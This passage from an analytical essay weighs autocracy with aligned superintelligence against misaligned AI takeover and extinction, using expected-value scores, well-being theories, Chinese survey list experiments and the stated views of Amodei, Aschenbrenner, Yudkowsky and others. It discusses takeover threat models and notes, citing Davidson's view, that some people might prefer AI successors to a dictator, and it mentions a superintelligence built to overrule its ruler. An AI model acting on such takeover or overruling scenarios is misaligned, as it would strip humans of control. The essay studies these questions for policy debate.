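Because scores have no lower limit, a small chance of a horrible future can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. Suppose an autocracy has a 98 per cent chance of a future that scores 1, the maximum, and a 2 per cent chance of one that scores −50. Its expected score is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02.

A mild autocracy that scores 0.1 becomes worse than an empty universe at a much smaller chance of the same horrible outcome, anything above about 0.2 per cent. But a takeover might also end in horrible suffering, through a near miss or careless use of digital minds. If the takeover otherwise scores 0 and its horrible outcome is equally bad, the autocracy is worse only if its chance of that outcome is at least 0.2 percentage points higher. Someone who counts the autocrat's possible cruelty but scores every takeover at exactly 0 ignores the risk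 of horrible suffering after a takeover.

Nobody can estimate these chances to within 0.2 percentage points. 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction, but says this is hard to know because there is so little research. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them. Neither outcome has ever happened, so a chance estimated at 2 per cent might really be 0.02 per cent, which could change the ranking.

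The −50 is as questionable as the 2 per cent. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman based on the assumption that the most intense pleasure and the most intense suffering are equally important and equally easy to produce. If so, and if the best future is the one with the most pleasure, the worst possible future scores about −1. A mild autocracy would then be no better than an empty future only if it carried about a 9 per cent chance of the worst one. A ruler who spent 1 per cent of his resources on a hell and the rest on a future worth 0.1 would still have a positive score. To reach −50, one must believe that the worst suffering is at least fifty times as bad as the greatest happiness is good. Many people believe something like this, and would refuse an hour of the worst torture even for fifty hours of bliss.

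A more general objection is that this reasoning lets anyone win the argument by imagining a sufficiently terrible future. If a one in a billion chance of a future worth −50 isn't alarming enough, they can imagine one worth −50 billion. Some philosophers therefore think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, though any cut-off seems arbitrary. The objection is weak against a 2 per cent chance, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. It is stronger against someone who admits that the chance is tiny and relies on how terrible the outcome would be.

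Acting on such figures can also be dangerous. Someone who concludes from two invented numbers that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction might accept a nuclear war to prevent it. DiGiovanni warns that people who try to minimise suffering with a poor model of the world can do more harm than good. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of astronomical suffering without making extinction more likely. People can support such measures without agreeing on how bad the worst futures would be.

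## Material comfort without political freedom

Suppose a ruler with an aligned superintelligence makes everyone healthy, rich and long-lived, and has no wish to hurt anybody. Ines, an invented citizen of this future, is 160 years old and feels thirty. She restores old boats, has close friends, and jokes about the ruler at dinner without fear. But she can't publish the jokes or start a political party, and no one will ever choose who governs. This is a mild autocracy at its best, and people disagree about how much it lacks.

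A comfortable life under an autocracy lacks a share in the power that citizens of a free country hold together, along with the right to publish and organise. This might seem a small loss, because a single voter in a large democracy hardly ever decides an election. If political freedom is valuable, its value must come from having that share or from what people can do with it.

### How well the lives would go

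Philosophers usually explain how good a life is for the person living it in terms of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A hedonist, who thinks only the balance of pleasure over pain matters, would find little wrong with Ines's life. On this view, being unable to vote does not make her life worse if she never minds it.

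The usual reply to hedonism is a thought experiment from Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to write a great novel or make a friend, not just to feel as if we had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of people refused in one study, by Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent in another.

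But people may refuse the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) discusses a reversed version, in which you learn that your present life is the simulation and may unplug. If people are reluctant to leave that life too, they can't simply be choosing reality. Weijers also tried a version that asked what would be best for a stranger and made neither life more familiar than the other. Refusals fell by about 40 percentage points, but over two fifths of people still refused. So the experience machine is evidence against hedonism, but much weaker evidence than philosophers once thought.

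Ines's boats really float and her friends really like her, which wouldn't be true if she were in a tank. Nozick's argument would count directly against her life only if the regime kept her happy by deceiving her, for example with AI companions that posed as human friends. He also objected to machines that would live our lives for us, and a superintelligence that did all the important work might come close to that. But it could do the same under an elected government, so we can't blame most of this loss on the autocracy.

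On a desire theory, Ines's life goes better the more she gets what she wants, so the lack of elections harms her only if she wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Children born under a permanent autocracy might understand elections no better. Some philosophers therefore ask what a person would want if she were fully informed. But even on this version of the theory, people benefit only from getting things they actually want. If Ines doesn't want a vote now, giving her one today wouldn't make her life better, even if she would want one after learning more. By this standard, a ruler could avoid harming his subjects if he made sure they never started to want a vote.

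Other philosophers think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Their lists often include friendship and knowledge, and may include autonomy, living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Ines has a good deal of autonomy because she chooses her work, her home and her friends, but censorship reduces it by making her less informed. Suppose autonomy is one of five equally important goods, and she has the other four in full but only 60 per cent of the autonomy she could have. If we average the goods, her life is 92 per cent as good as it could be. If we multiply them, because we think a life without autonomy would be worthless, the figure is 60 per cent.

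### Adapted preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it in response to what is available, usually by wanting less. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Jon Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, and Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have also criticised them. If Ines is content because she has stopped wanting the political freedom she can't have, her contentment is little evidence in the regime's favour, since the regime denies her that freedom.

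This objection can apply too broadly. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who loses her hearing and comes to love painting hasn't made a mistake. Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) replies that the objection relies on a questionable idea of what a preference is. A woman who makes the best of a bad marriage may still prefer a good one, in which case a desire theorist can say that she is badly off.

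It therefore matters how Ines came to be indifferent to politics, and whether she would stay indifferent if she had a real alternative. She may just find politics dull, as many voters do. But if her school taught her that elections always end in massacres, her indifference is based on a false belief.

An experiment in China suggests that some political indifference under censorship is shallow. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to read politically sensitive material. But after temporary encouragement, they kept reading it, and their beliefs and attitudes changed substantially and persistently, though this doesn't show that they became happier. The results suggest that people may not look for political information until they have had some, and a superintelligent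 censor could keep them from ever getting any.

### What people in China report

Surveys of present-day China give a rough idea of how content people can be without political freedom. China's place in international happiness rankings varies from one ranking to another, so changes over time are more informative. In 2012, Richard Easterlin and colleagues found that life satisfaction in China had fallen after 1990 and then partly recovered. By 2010 it was no higher than in 1990, although consumption per person had roughly quadrupled. They linked the fall to unemployment and the loss of the old social safety net. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so regime change can't explain the pattern. People seem to care about security as well as wealth, and a generous autocrat could provide both.

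When interviewers ask directly, about nine in ten Chinese citizens express support for the government. Some of them may be afraid to say anything else. Researchers try to get around this with a list experiment, which works as follows:

1. They divide people at random into two groups.
2. They show the first group three harmless statements and ask each person how many she agrees with, but not which ones.
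3. They show the second group the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership", and ask the same question.
4. They subtract the first group's average from the second's. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.5, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

A person's answer reveals her view only if she agrees with every statement or with none, so researchers pick a set of harmless statements that few people would accept in full or reject in full.

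Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran online list experiments in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. They used quotas to match respondents to the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province. They also asked direct questions, and the first column of figures below comes from June.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
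| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

The difference was more striking for protest. When asked directly, 64 per cent of people said they would not protest against the government, and 8 per cent of that group, or about 5 per cent of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. The list experiments suggested that nearly 40 per cent of respondents stay away from protests out of fear. Ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi than Han Chinese people did when asked directly, but in the list experiments support was about 20 percentage points higher among Han Chinese people.

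On average, the direct questions overstated support by more than 25 points. An earlier review of 21 studies found an average of 14 points across autocracies, and an earlier study of Putin's popularity in Russia found 7. Most other list experiments in China also found that direct questions overstate support. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects estimates of between 62 and 77 per cent for trust in or support for national leaders or the central government. However, one earlier study found that direct questions overstated trust by only 4 points.

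Carter, Carter and Schick regard their figures as upper limits, since people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. The method can also err in the other direction, because someone who skims the longer list may overlook a statement she agrees with. Most likely, a majority of Chinese people support their leaders and a large minority hide their opposition. On a desire theory, a permanent autocracy would be a loss to that minority, however comfortable it made them. But the supporters' views are weak evidence of what they would choose in a free society, because they formed those views under censorship.

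### The kindly master

Someone could accept that Ines's life goes very well for her and still object to the ruler's power over her. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, draws on a Roman idea of freedom to explain why. Another agent dominates you in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, for example by removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving you about it. This is true even if the agent never interferes and you don't know that it could.

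Pettit's main example is a slave whose master is so gentle that the slave can do almost anything. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit told Mounk that such a slave could act freely "only because the master allowed them". Pettit thinks free people are secure enough to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Ines can joke at dinner only as long as the ruler is happy to let her.

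Critics may wonder what Ines has lost if the ruler never changes his mind. If only the risk of interference matters, she is better off under a ruler with a one in a million chance of turning on her than in a democracy with a one in a hundred chance of electing a tyrant. But Pettit objects to her dependence on the ruler's will, which remains however low the risk is. People who share his reaction to the kindly master will think she is missing something important, though a strict hedonist won't think she is missing anything.

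An autocrat could make his subjects less dependent on him without holding elections. Pettit distinguishes three powers of a state: to keep people inside its borders, to treat individuals differently at will, and to choose the laws. A ruler could limit the first by letting people emigrate, if there were anywhere to go, and the second by building a superintelligence that refused any order to break the law. Ines would still depend on his goodwill if he could later reprogram it. If he couldn't, she would be much more secure, but he would still choose the laws. Pettit thinks citizens must share control of the state so equally that someone who loses out from a decision, such as a person who gets a new prison next door, has good reason to think it was just tough luck.

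The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is inferiority to other people, and as Pettit describes his view, only individual human beings can stand above you in this way. Pettit's definition would apparently count even a comfortable life after an AI takeover as domination, since the AI could interfere at will. But on Kolodny's view, the AI's rule alone would not make any human superior to another, so, oddly, the AI might be better than a dictator in this one respect.

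### Freedom as a way to correct errors

Freedom is both the main goal of development and the principal means to it, according to Sen in *Amartya Sen Shares His Theory of Development As Freedom*. As a goal, it matters even when the government performs perfectly. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) calls exclusion from the political life of one's community a major deprivation. Hamilton's account of Sen's view adds that a free press improves people's lives directly, because people want to communicate and to understand the world. Ines can get only part of this from private conversation.

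Sen's most famous evidence for freedom as a means is his claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, four years before independence. Democratic India in 1973 and Botswana in the early 1980s had severe droughts without famine. China's government kept the policies behind the Great Leap famine in place for three years. Sen thinks this was possible because China had no free press or opposition party to attack them.

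The claim has limits. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) tests it against the famine of 1966–67 in Bihar, a state in democratic India. Elections also do less about hardship that isn't dramatic enough to make the news. In a 1989 book, Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen estimated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused as many extra deaths about every eight years as the Chinese famine had.

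In 1999 Sen thought there was probably no clear link between democracy and economic growth in either direction. Later, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. They found that 25 years after becoming democratic, a country has about 20 per cent higher income per person than it would have had otherwise, which is about 0.7 per cent of extra growth a year.

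Countries tend to become democratic just after their economies have dipped, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries with similar recent incomes, using two different statistical methods. They also used democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves to set aside political changes that a country's own economic prospects might have caused, which gave an estimate of about 25 per cent. Their evidence on why democracy helps is less clear-cut, but it suggests more investment, schooling and health care, and less unrest. Acemoglu also told MIT News that democracies are more willing to end the special favours that autocrats give their cronies.

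### What a superintelligence could replace

An extra 20 per cent of income would hardly matter to people who were already immensely rich, and a ruler with a superintelligence would not need newspapers to learn that a province was starving. So political freedom would mostly stop being useful as a source of wealth or information. But elections and a free press also give rulers a reason to act on what they know. A superintelligence couldn't make up for the loss of that pressure unless the ruler already cared about his people or had built it to overrule him.

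China's zero-COVID policy shows how the existing checks could weaken. For nearly three years, a phone app could determine whether people were allowed to enter a shop or board a train. The government dropped most of the rules in December 2022, soon after protests in many cities. By then, the policy had also become ruinously expensive. With a superintelligence, the same controls might cost almost nothing, and the police could stop a protest before it began. If the ruler believed the controls were good for people, better information about infections might not change his mind.

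Sen also argues that people work out what they value by discussing it in public. He gives the example of Kerala, an Indian state whose birth rate fell below China's without coercion, partly because people had debated what large families did to young women's lives. A superintelligence could predict how such a debate would end and tell the ruler, but people would not have reached the conclusion themselves. Its predictions might also be poor if people had never been free to hold similar debates. Suppressing these debates would also put at risk the moral progress that depends on open argument.

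Sen points out that people may hardly miss democracy's protection while everything is going well. Everything is going well for Ines by assumption, so her case leaves out much of what freedom is for. Suppose a kind regime has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning cruel each century, and that nobody can correct it if it does. The regime would have only about a 37 per cent chance of staying kind for 100,000 years. A free society could turn cruel too, but its citizens would have a better chance of correcting it.

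### A score for the comfortable future

If we assume that the regime stays kind, we can isolate how much worse the lack of political freedom makes a society. Imagine a society just like Ines's, except that its people are politically free. You can swap her society for that one, but with some risk of getting an empty universe instead. The highest risk you would accept shows how much worse you think the unfree society is. If the free society scores 0.5 and an empty universe scores 0, someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk scores Ines's society at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Someone who would accept at most a 60 per cent risk scores it at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

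A hedonist would accept almost no risk unless the lack of freedom made people unhappy. Hedonists might still score both societies far below 1, because the best future could contain much more intense pleasure than either, but freedom would have little to do with that. On a desire theory, the acceptable risk depends on how many people want political freedom and how strongly they want it. The acceptable risk would be considerable if hidden opposition were as common as list experiments suggest it is in China, and close to zero if nobody had ever wanted a vote. On an objective list theory, it depends on how much of a good life requires autonomy, and whether autonomy includes a say in government.

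Pettit's view doesn't imply a particular score. People who find the kindly master intolerable might accept a large risk to be free of him, and many revolutionaries have risked death for freedom. But they risked their own lives, usually for the sake of people who would live on, and most were fighting rulers who treated them badly. Anyone who scores Ines's society at 0 or below must think it would be no worse if she and everyone else had never existed, and few people who value freedom believe that.

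## Ranking the outcomes under different ethical views

Two people could agree on every fact about life under an autocracy and after an AI takeover but rank the two outcomes in opposite order because they hold different ethical views.

### People now alive

For someone who cares only about people who already exist, the harm of extinction is the deaths of about eight billion people. A mild autocracy is clearly better, because nearly everyone would live, perhaps for centuries if superintelligence could cure ageing. A takeover that some people survive falls in between. Suppose death scores 0, a long life in a free society scores 1, and a long life under a mild autocracy scores 0.7. If half of humanity survived a takeover, which is roughly Greenblatt's guess, and the survivors' lives scored 0.5, the average score for everyone now alive would be 0.25.

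Permanence matters less on this view, since a regime that lasted a billion years would harm no more of today's people than one that ended when the last of them died. But a cruel autocracy could still be worse than extinction if it kept people alive to torment them.

Anyone who cares only about people now alive also has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to China. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could have saved all of them, waiting ten years would mean about 600 million avoidable deaths, or 7.5 per cent of humanity. The wait would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

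### The long future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10^23 people at once, so each second of delay in settling it would prevent about 10^14 possible lives. But he thought utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

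Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. A permanent autocracy could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if all its subjects were happy. If it achieved a tenth of what a free future would, the loss would be nine-tenths of the loss from extinction. Someone who adds up value in this way should rank the autocracy above an empty universe but fear it almost as much.

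Many people distrust this way of adding up lives. If the future could hold 10^30 lives, raising the chance of a good future by one in a trillion would be worth 10^18 lives on average, which would seem to justify killing everyone on Earth to achieve it. Most people would reject that conclusion, including many who think the distant future matters a great deal.

### Suffering

On the strictest version of the view that preventing suffering comes first, happiness doesn't count at all. No outcome could then be better than an empty universe, and even the freest society would be worse than extinction because some of its members would feel pain, even if only minor pain. A more common position is that happiness counts but suffering counts for more.

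If suffering counts for more than happiness, the ranking depends on how much more. Suppose an autocracy would contain 0.3 units of happiness and 0.005 units of suffering, while a free society would contain 0.9 and 0.001. If it takes w units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, the autocracy scores 0.3 − 0.005w, which is below zero when w is more than 60. The free society's score stays positive until w reaches 900. Anyone who sets w between 60 and 900 would rank the free society first, an empty universe second and the autocracy last.

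An AI takeover that left no minds in existence would count as the empty universe, but one that filled the galaxy with suffering workers might be worse than either society.

### Rights, justice and the survival of humanity

Someone who believes in rights may object to an autocracy however well its subjects live, because they never agreed to the ruler's power. But rights are also a reason not to risk people's lives to avoid autocracy. A government that builds a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people who never consented, most of them foreigners with no vote. A person who treats rights as firm limits might refuse both to help the autocrat and to take the risk, even if someone else then did something worse. Such a person's views are about what people may do, and may not translate into scores for outcomes.

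An autocracy could also look worse if we consider justice as well as its subjects' welfare. A ruler who took power by murder would benefit from it for as long as he lived, and his victims' families might have to thank him for their comforts.

People who value the continuation of humanity have the clearest reason to prefer an autocracy to a takeover. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if we knew that humanity was about to end. Under most autocracies people would still raise children, speak Tamil and argue about football. People at the other extreme don't mind human extinction in itself. Forethought notes that Andrew Critch calls this attitude "successionism". These people might prefer a takeover to any dictator if they expected the AI's civilisation to be a good one.

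The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook had a similar dispute in print in 1958, about nuclear weapons. Russell would have accepted communist rule of the whole world to avoid a war that ended humanity, partly because he expected communist rule to change eventually. Hook denied that survival was worth any sacrifice, and thought that being willing to fight was the best way to keep both peace and freedom. Russell's argument is weaker if a superintelligence can make a tyranny permanent.

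### The break-even point

Suppose a free country has to choose between letting an autocracy build an aligned superintelligence and building its own first, with some chance p that its own will be misaligned and take over. Let L be the score of a liberal future with aligned superintelligence, A the score of the autocrat-aligned future, and M the score of the misaligned takeover, with L above M. If the country builds its own, the expected score is

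(1 − p)L + pM = L − p(L − M).

A certain A is better than this when A > L − p(L − M), which is the same as p(L − M) > L − A. Dividing both sides by L − M, which is positive, gives

p > (L − A) / (L − M).

The top of the fraction is how much worse the autocracy is than the liberal future, and the bottom is how much worse the takeover is. Four cases, all with L = 1, show how much the answer can vary.

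| A | M | (L − A) / (L − M) | When the certain autocracy is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | When the chance of misalignment is above 30% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | When the chance of misalignment is above 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | About 1.29 | Never |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | Never |

Setting L to 1 just means measuring the other outcomes against the liberal future. If the liberal future scored 0.5, the autocracy scored 0.05 and M stayed at 0, the threshold would still be 90 per cent.

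A score of 0.7 might suit someone who cares about people now alive and expects a mild autocracy, and 0.1 someone who adds up value across galaxies. Even if they had the same beliefs about AI and China, including a 50 per cent chance of misalignment, the person who cares about the present should let the autocracy go first and the other should take the gamble.

In the last two cases the fraction is above 1, and no probability can be that high. This happens whenever M is above A. A person with these scores, who might expect good AI successors or a cruel dictator, would rather lose control to a misaligned AI than give the autocrat an aligned one. If the autocracy were about to build a superintelligence, they should hope that its engineers fail to align it. Many people would find that hard to accept, and it is a useful check on whether they believe their scores.

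### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only if the autocrat's superintelligence is certain to be aligned. If it has a chance q of being misaligned, letting the autocracy go first is worth only (1 − q)A + qM. With A = 0.7, M = 0 and q = 50 per cent, this value is 0.35, so the threshold for the free country's own risk rises from 30 to 65 per cent. If the two countries' risks were equal and below 100 per cent, the free country would do better to build its own than to let the autocracy go first. But racing might raise both risks, and it might be better still if neither country built one.

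The comparison also leaves out war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising advances in AI could make conflict between great powers more likely. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance, a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a similar worry about Taiwan, which Beijing might attack if it thought American companies were close to AGI and would soon have a permanent advantage. A large American lead could persuade China that fighting was hopeless, or make it desperate enough to attack.

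Even a modest chance of war can change which option scores higher. With A = 0.7, M = 0 and a 25 per cent chance of misalignment, building first has an expected score of 0.75, compared with 0.7 for letting the autocracy go first. If building first also carried a 10 per cent chance of a war that reduced the future's score to 0.2, its expected score would fall to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.695, slightly below 0.7.

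The countries could also make a deal. Suppose A = 0.1, M = 0 and racing carries a 50 per cent chance of misalignment. Racing then scores 0.5 and letting the autocracy go first scores 0.1. If the two sides agreed to work slowly and divide space equally, half the future would be free and half autocratic, for a score of 0.55. A remaining 5 per cent chance of misalignment would lower that to about 0.52, still better than either alternative. This assumes that each side could check whether the other was cheating, which would be the hardest part of the deal.

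A deal looks even better to someone who thinks extra resources matter less the more you have. Suppose 10^20 stars are within reach and each tenfold increase in stars adds the same amount of value. Half the stars would then be worth more than 98 per cent as much as all of them, because the base-10 logarithm of half of 10^20 is about 19.7, compared with 20 for the whole. A country with these values would be foolish to run a large risk of extinction to get the other half.

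### Amodei on autocracy and pacing

Public figures rarely score these outcomes, so we have to infer their values from the risks they would accept. This is difficult because someone who wants to beat China may think an autocracy would be terrible, or may just think American companies are likely to succeed at alignment.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks those he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He also says autocracy may become unacceptable once AI is powerful, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

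All this suggests a low A, but he doesn't say that extinction would be better. His company, Anthropic, also holds in its paper *2028* that democracies must lead in AI.

By September, Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and he wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he does not want to slow down indefinitely. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard summarises him as concluding that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

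*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case against a pause on three claims: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and AI can be built safely. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. We can't infer from this how he ranks A and M, because if nobody could build AI safely, an autocrat couldn't either, and an autocrat-aligned superintelligence would not be one of the options.

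His position depends mainly on how likely misalignment is. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If those choices reduced the chance of misalignment to 2 per cent, and M was 0, building first would score 0.98. Even someone who expected the autocracy to be fairly pleasant could then agree with him. If the chance of misalignment was 50 per cent, he would reach the same conclusion only if he scored A below 0.5.

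Amodei's critics dispute different parts of this argument. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to his probability, complaining that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't really argue for it. Bauschard finds a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would remain obedient to the state. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a state can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, which would make a Chinese lead less bad for foreigners.

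The trade-off may also be smaller than his argument suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that slowing down might delay it little or not at all overall. If so, the United States could slow down to reduce the chance of misalignment without making a Chinese victory much more likely. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, for example if export controls stopped working or if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't.

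### Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and others

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the best-known case for winning the race to superintelligence in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". In a passage quoted in 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*, he warns that obedient robot forces could end a dictator's risk of being overthrown. He also says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, so his low opinion of an autocracy with aligned superintelligence comes partly from uncertainty about what the party would do with permanent power.

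Aschenbrenner calls alignment an unsolved but solvable problem, and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. He wants a healthy lead over China partly so that the leader can use some of it to work on safety. His argument therefore depends on probabilities as well as values, because he thinks a close race would make misalignment more likely. He could accept a high risk of misalignment if he scored A at 0.1, but not if he scored it at 0.7. He doesn't give a score.

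Yudkowsky's position depends even more on probability. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. If the chance of misalignment were 99 per cent and M were 0, building first would score 0.01, so a guaranteed autocracy would be better if it scored anything above that. But he thinks an autocrat would fail too, so he is not choosing between A and M. He wants all countries, including China, to stop. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. This reflects a value judgement that a nuclear war with some survivors would be better than a takeover with none.

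If a worldwide halt succeeded and researchers later solved alignment, an authoritarian might capture the project. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace asks whether it would be better for the world to end than to run that risk, a question that Yudkowsky's position avoids. Tetraspace even considers how an ordinary person could act on such a belief, for example by telling people not to donate to MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Tetraspace finds this far too convoluted, and also balks at deciding the fate of so many other people.

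According to Tetraspace, MIRI doesn't want to make "no authoritarians" a condition of a halt, because the halt needs China's support. Once people had made sure that everyone would survive, they could fight over who controls a superintelligence. This is a sensible reply if the halt leaves time for that fight, but it doesn't settle which outcome to prefer if the authoritarian wins.

Tetraspace also describes how people who care most about survival could end up helping a dictator. They might realize that if they refused, he would replace them with loyal incompetents who would get everyone killed, so they would align his superintelligence themselves. By the formula, helping him makes sense for anyone who ranks A above M, but someone who scores A at −1 should refuse.

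Some people's statements imply that A is quite high. Herd, for example, gives one person with a superintelligence a 90 to 99 per cent chance of producing a good or very good future, but we can't work out his value for A without knowing how bad he thinks the worst rulers would be. Suppose the chance is 95 per cent and the good future is as good as the liberal one. If the other 5 per cent leads to a future that scores −5, A is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.7, and with M at 0 the threshold is 30 per cent. If the bad future scores −20 instead, A is −0.05 and there is no threshold.

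Davidson leans the other way, towards scoring M above A, at least when A means one person seizing control of the world. If he is right, a certain human takeover would be worse than any chance of misalignment, however high. But his view depends largely on his prediction that misaligned AIs would keep some decent values and lack human cruelty. Someone who shared all his values but expected the AI to care only about something like making paperclips could prefer the dictator.
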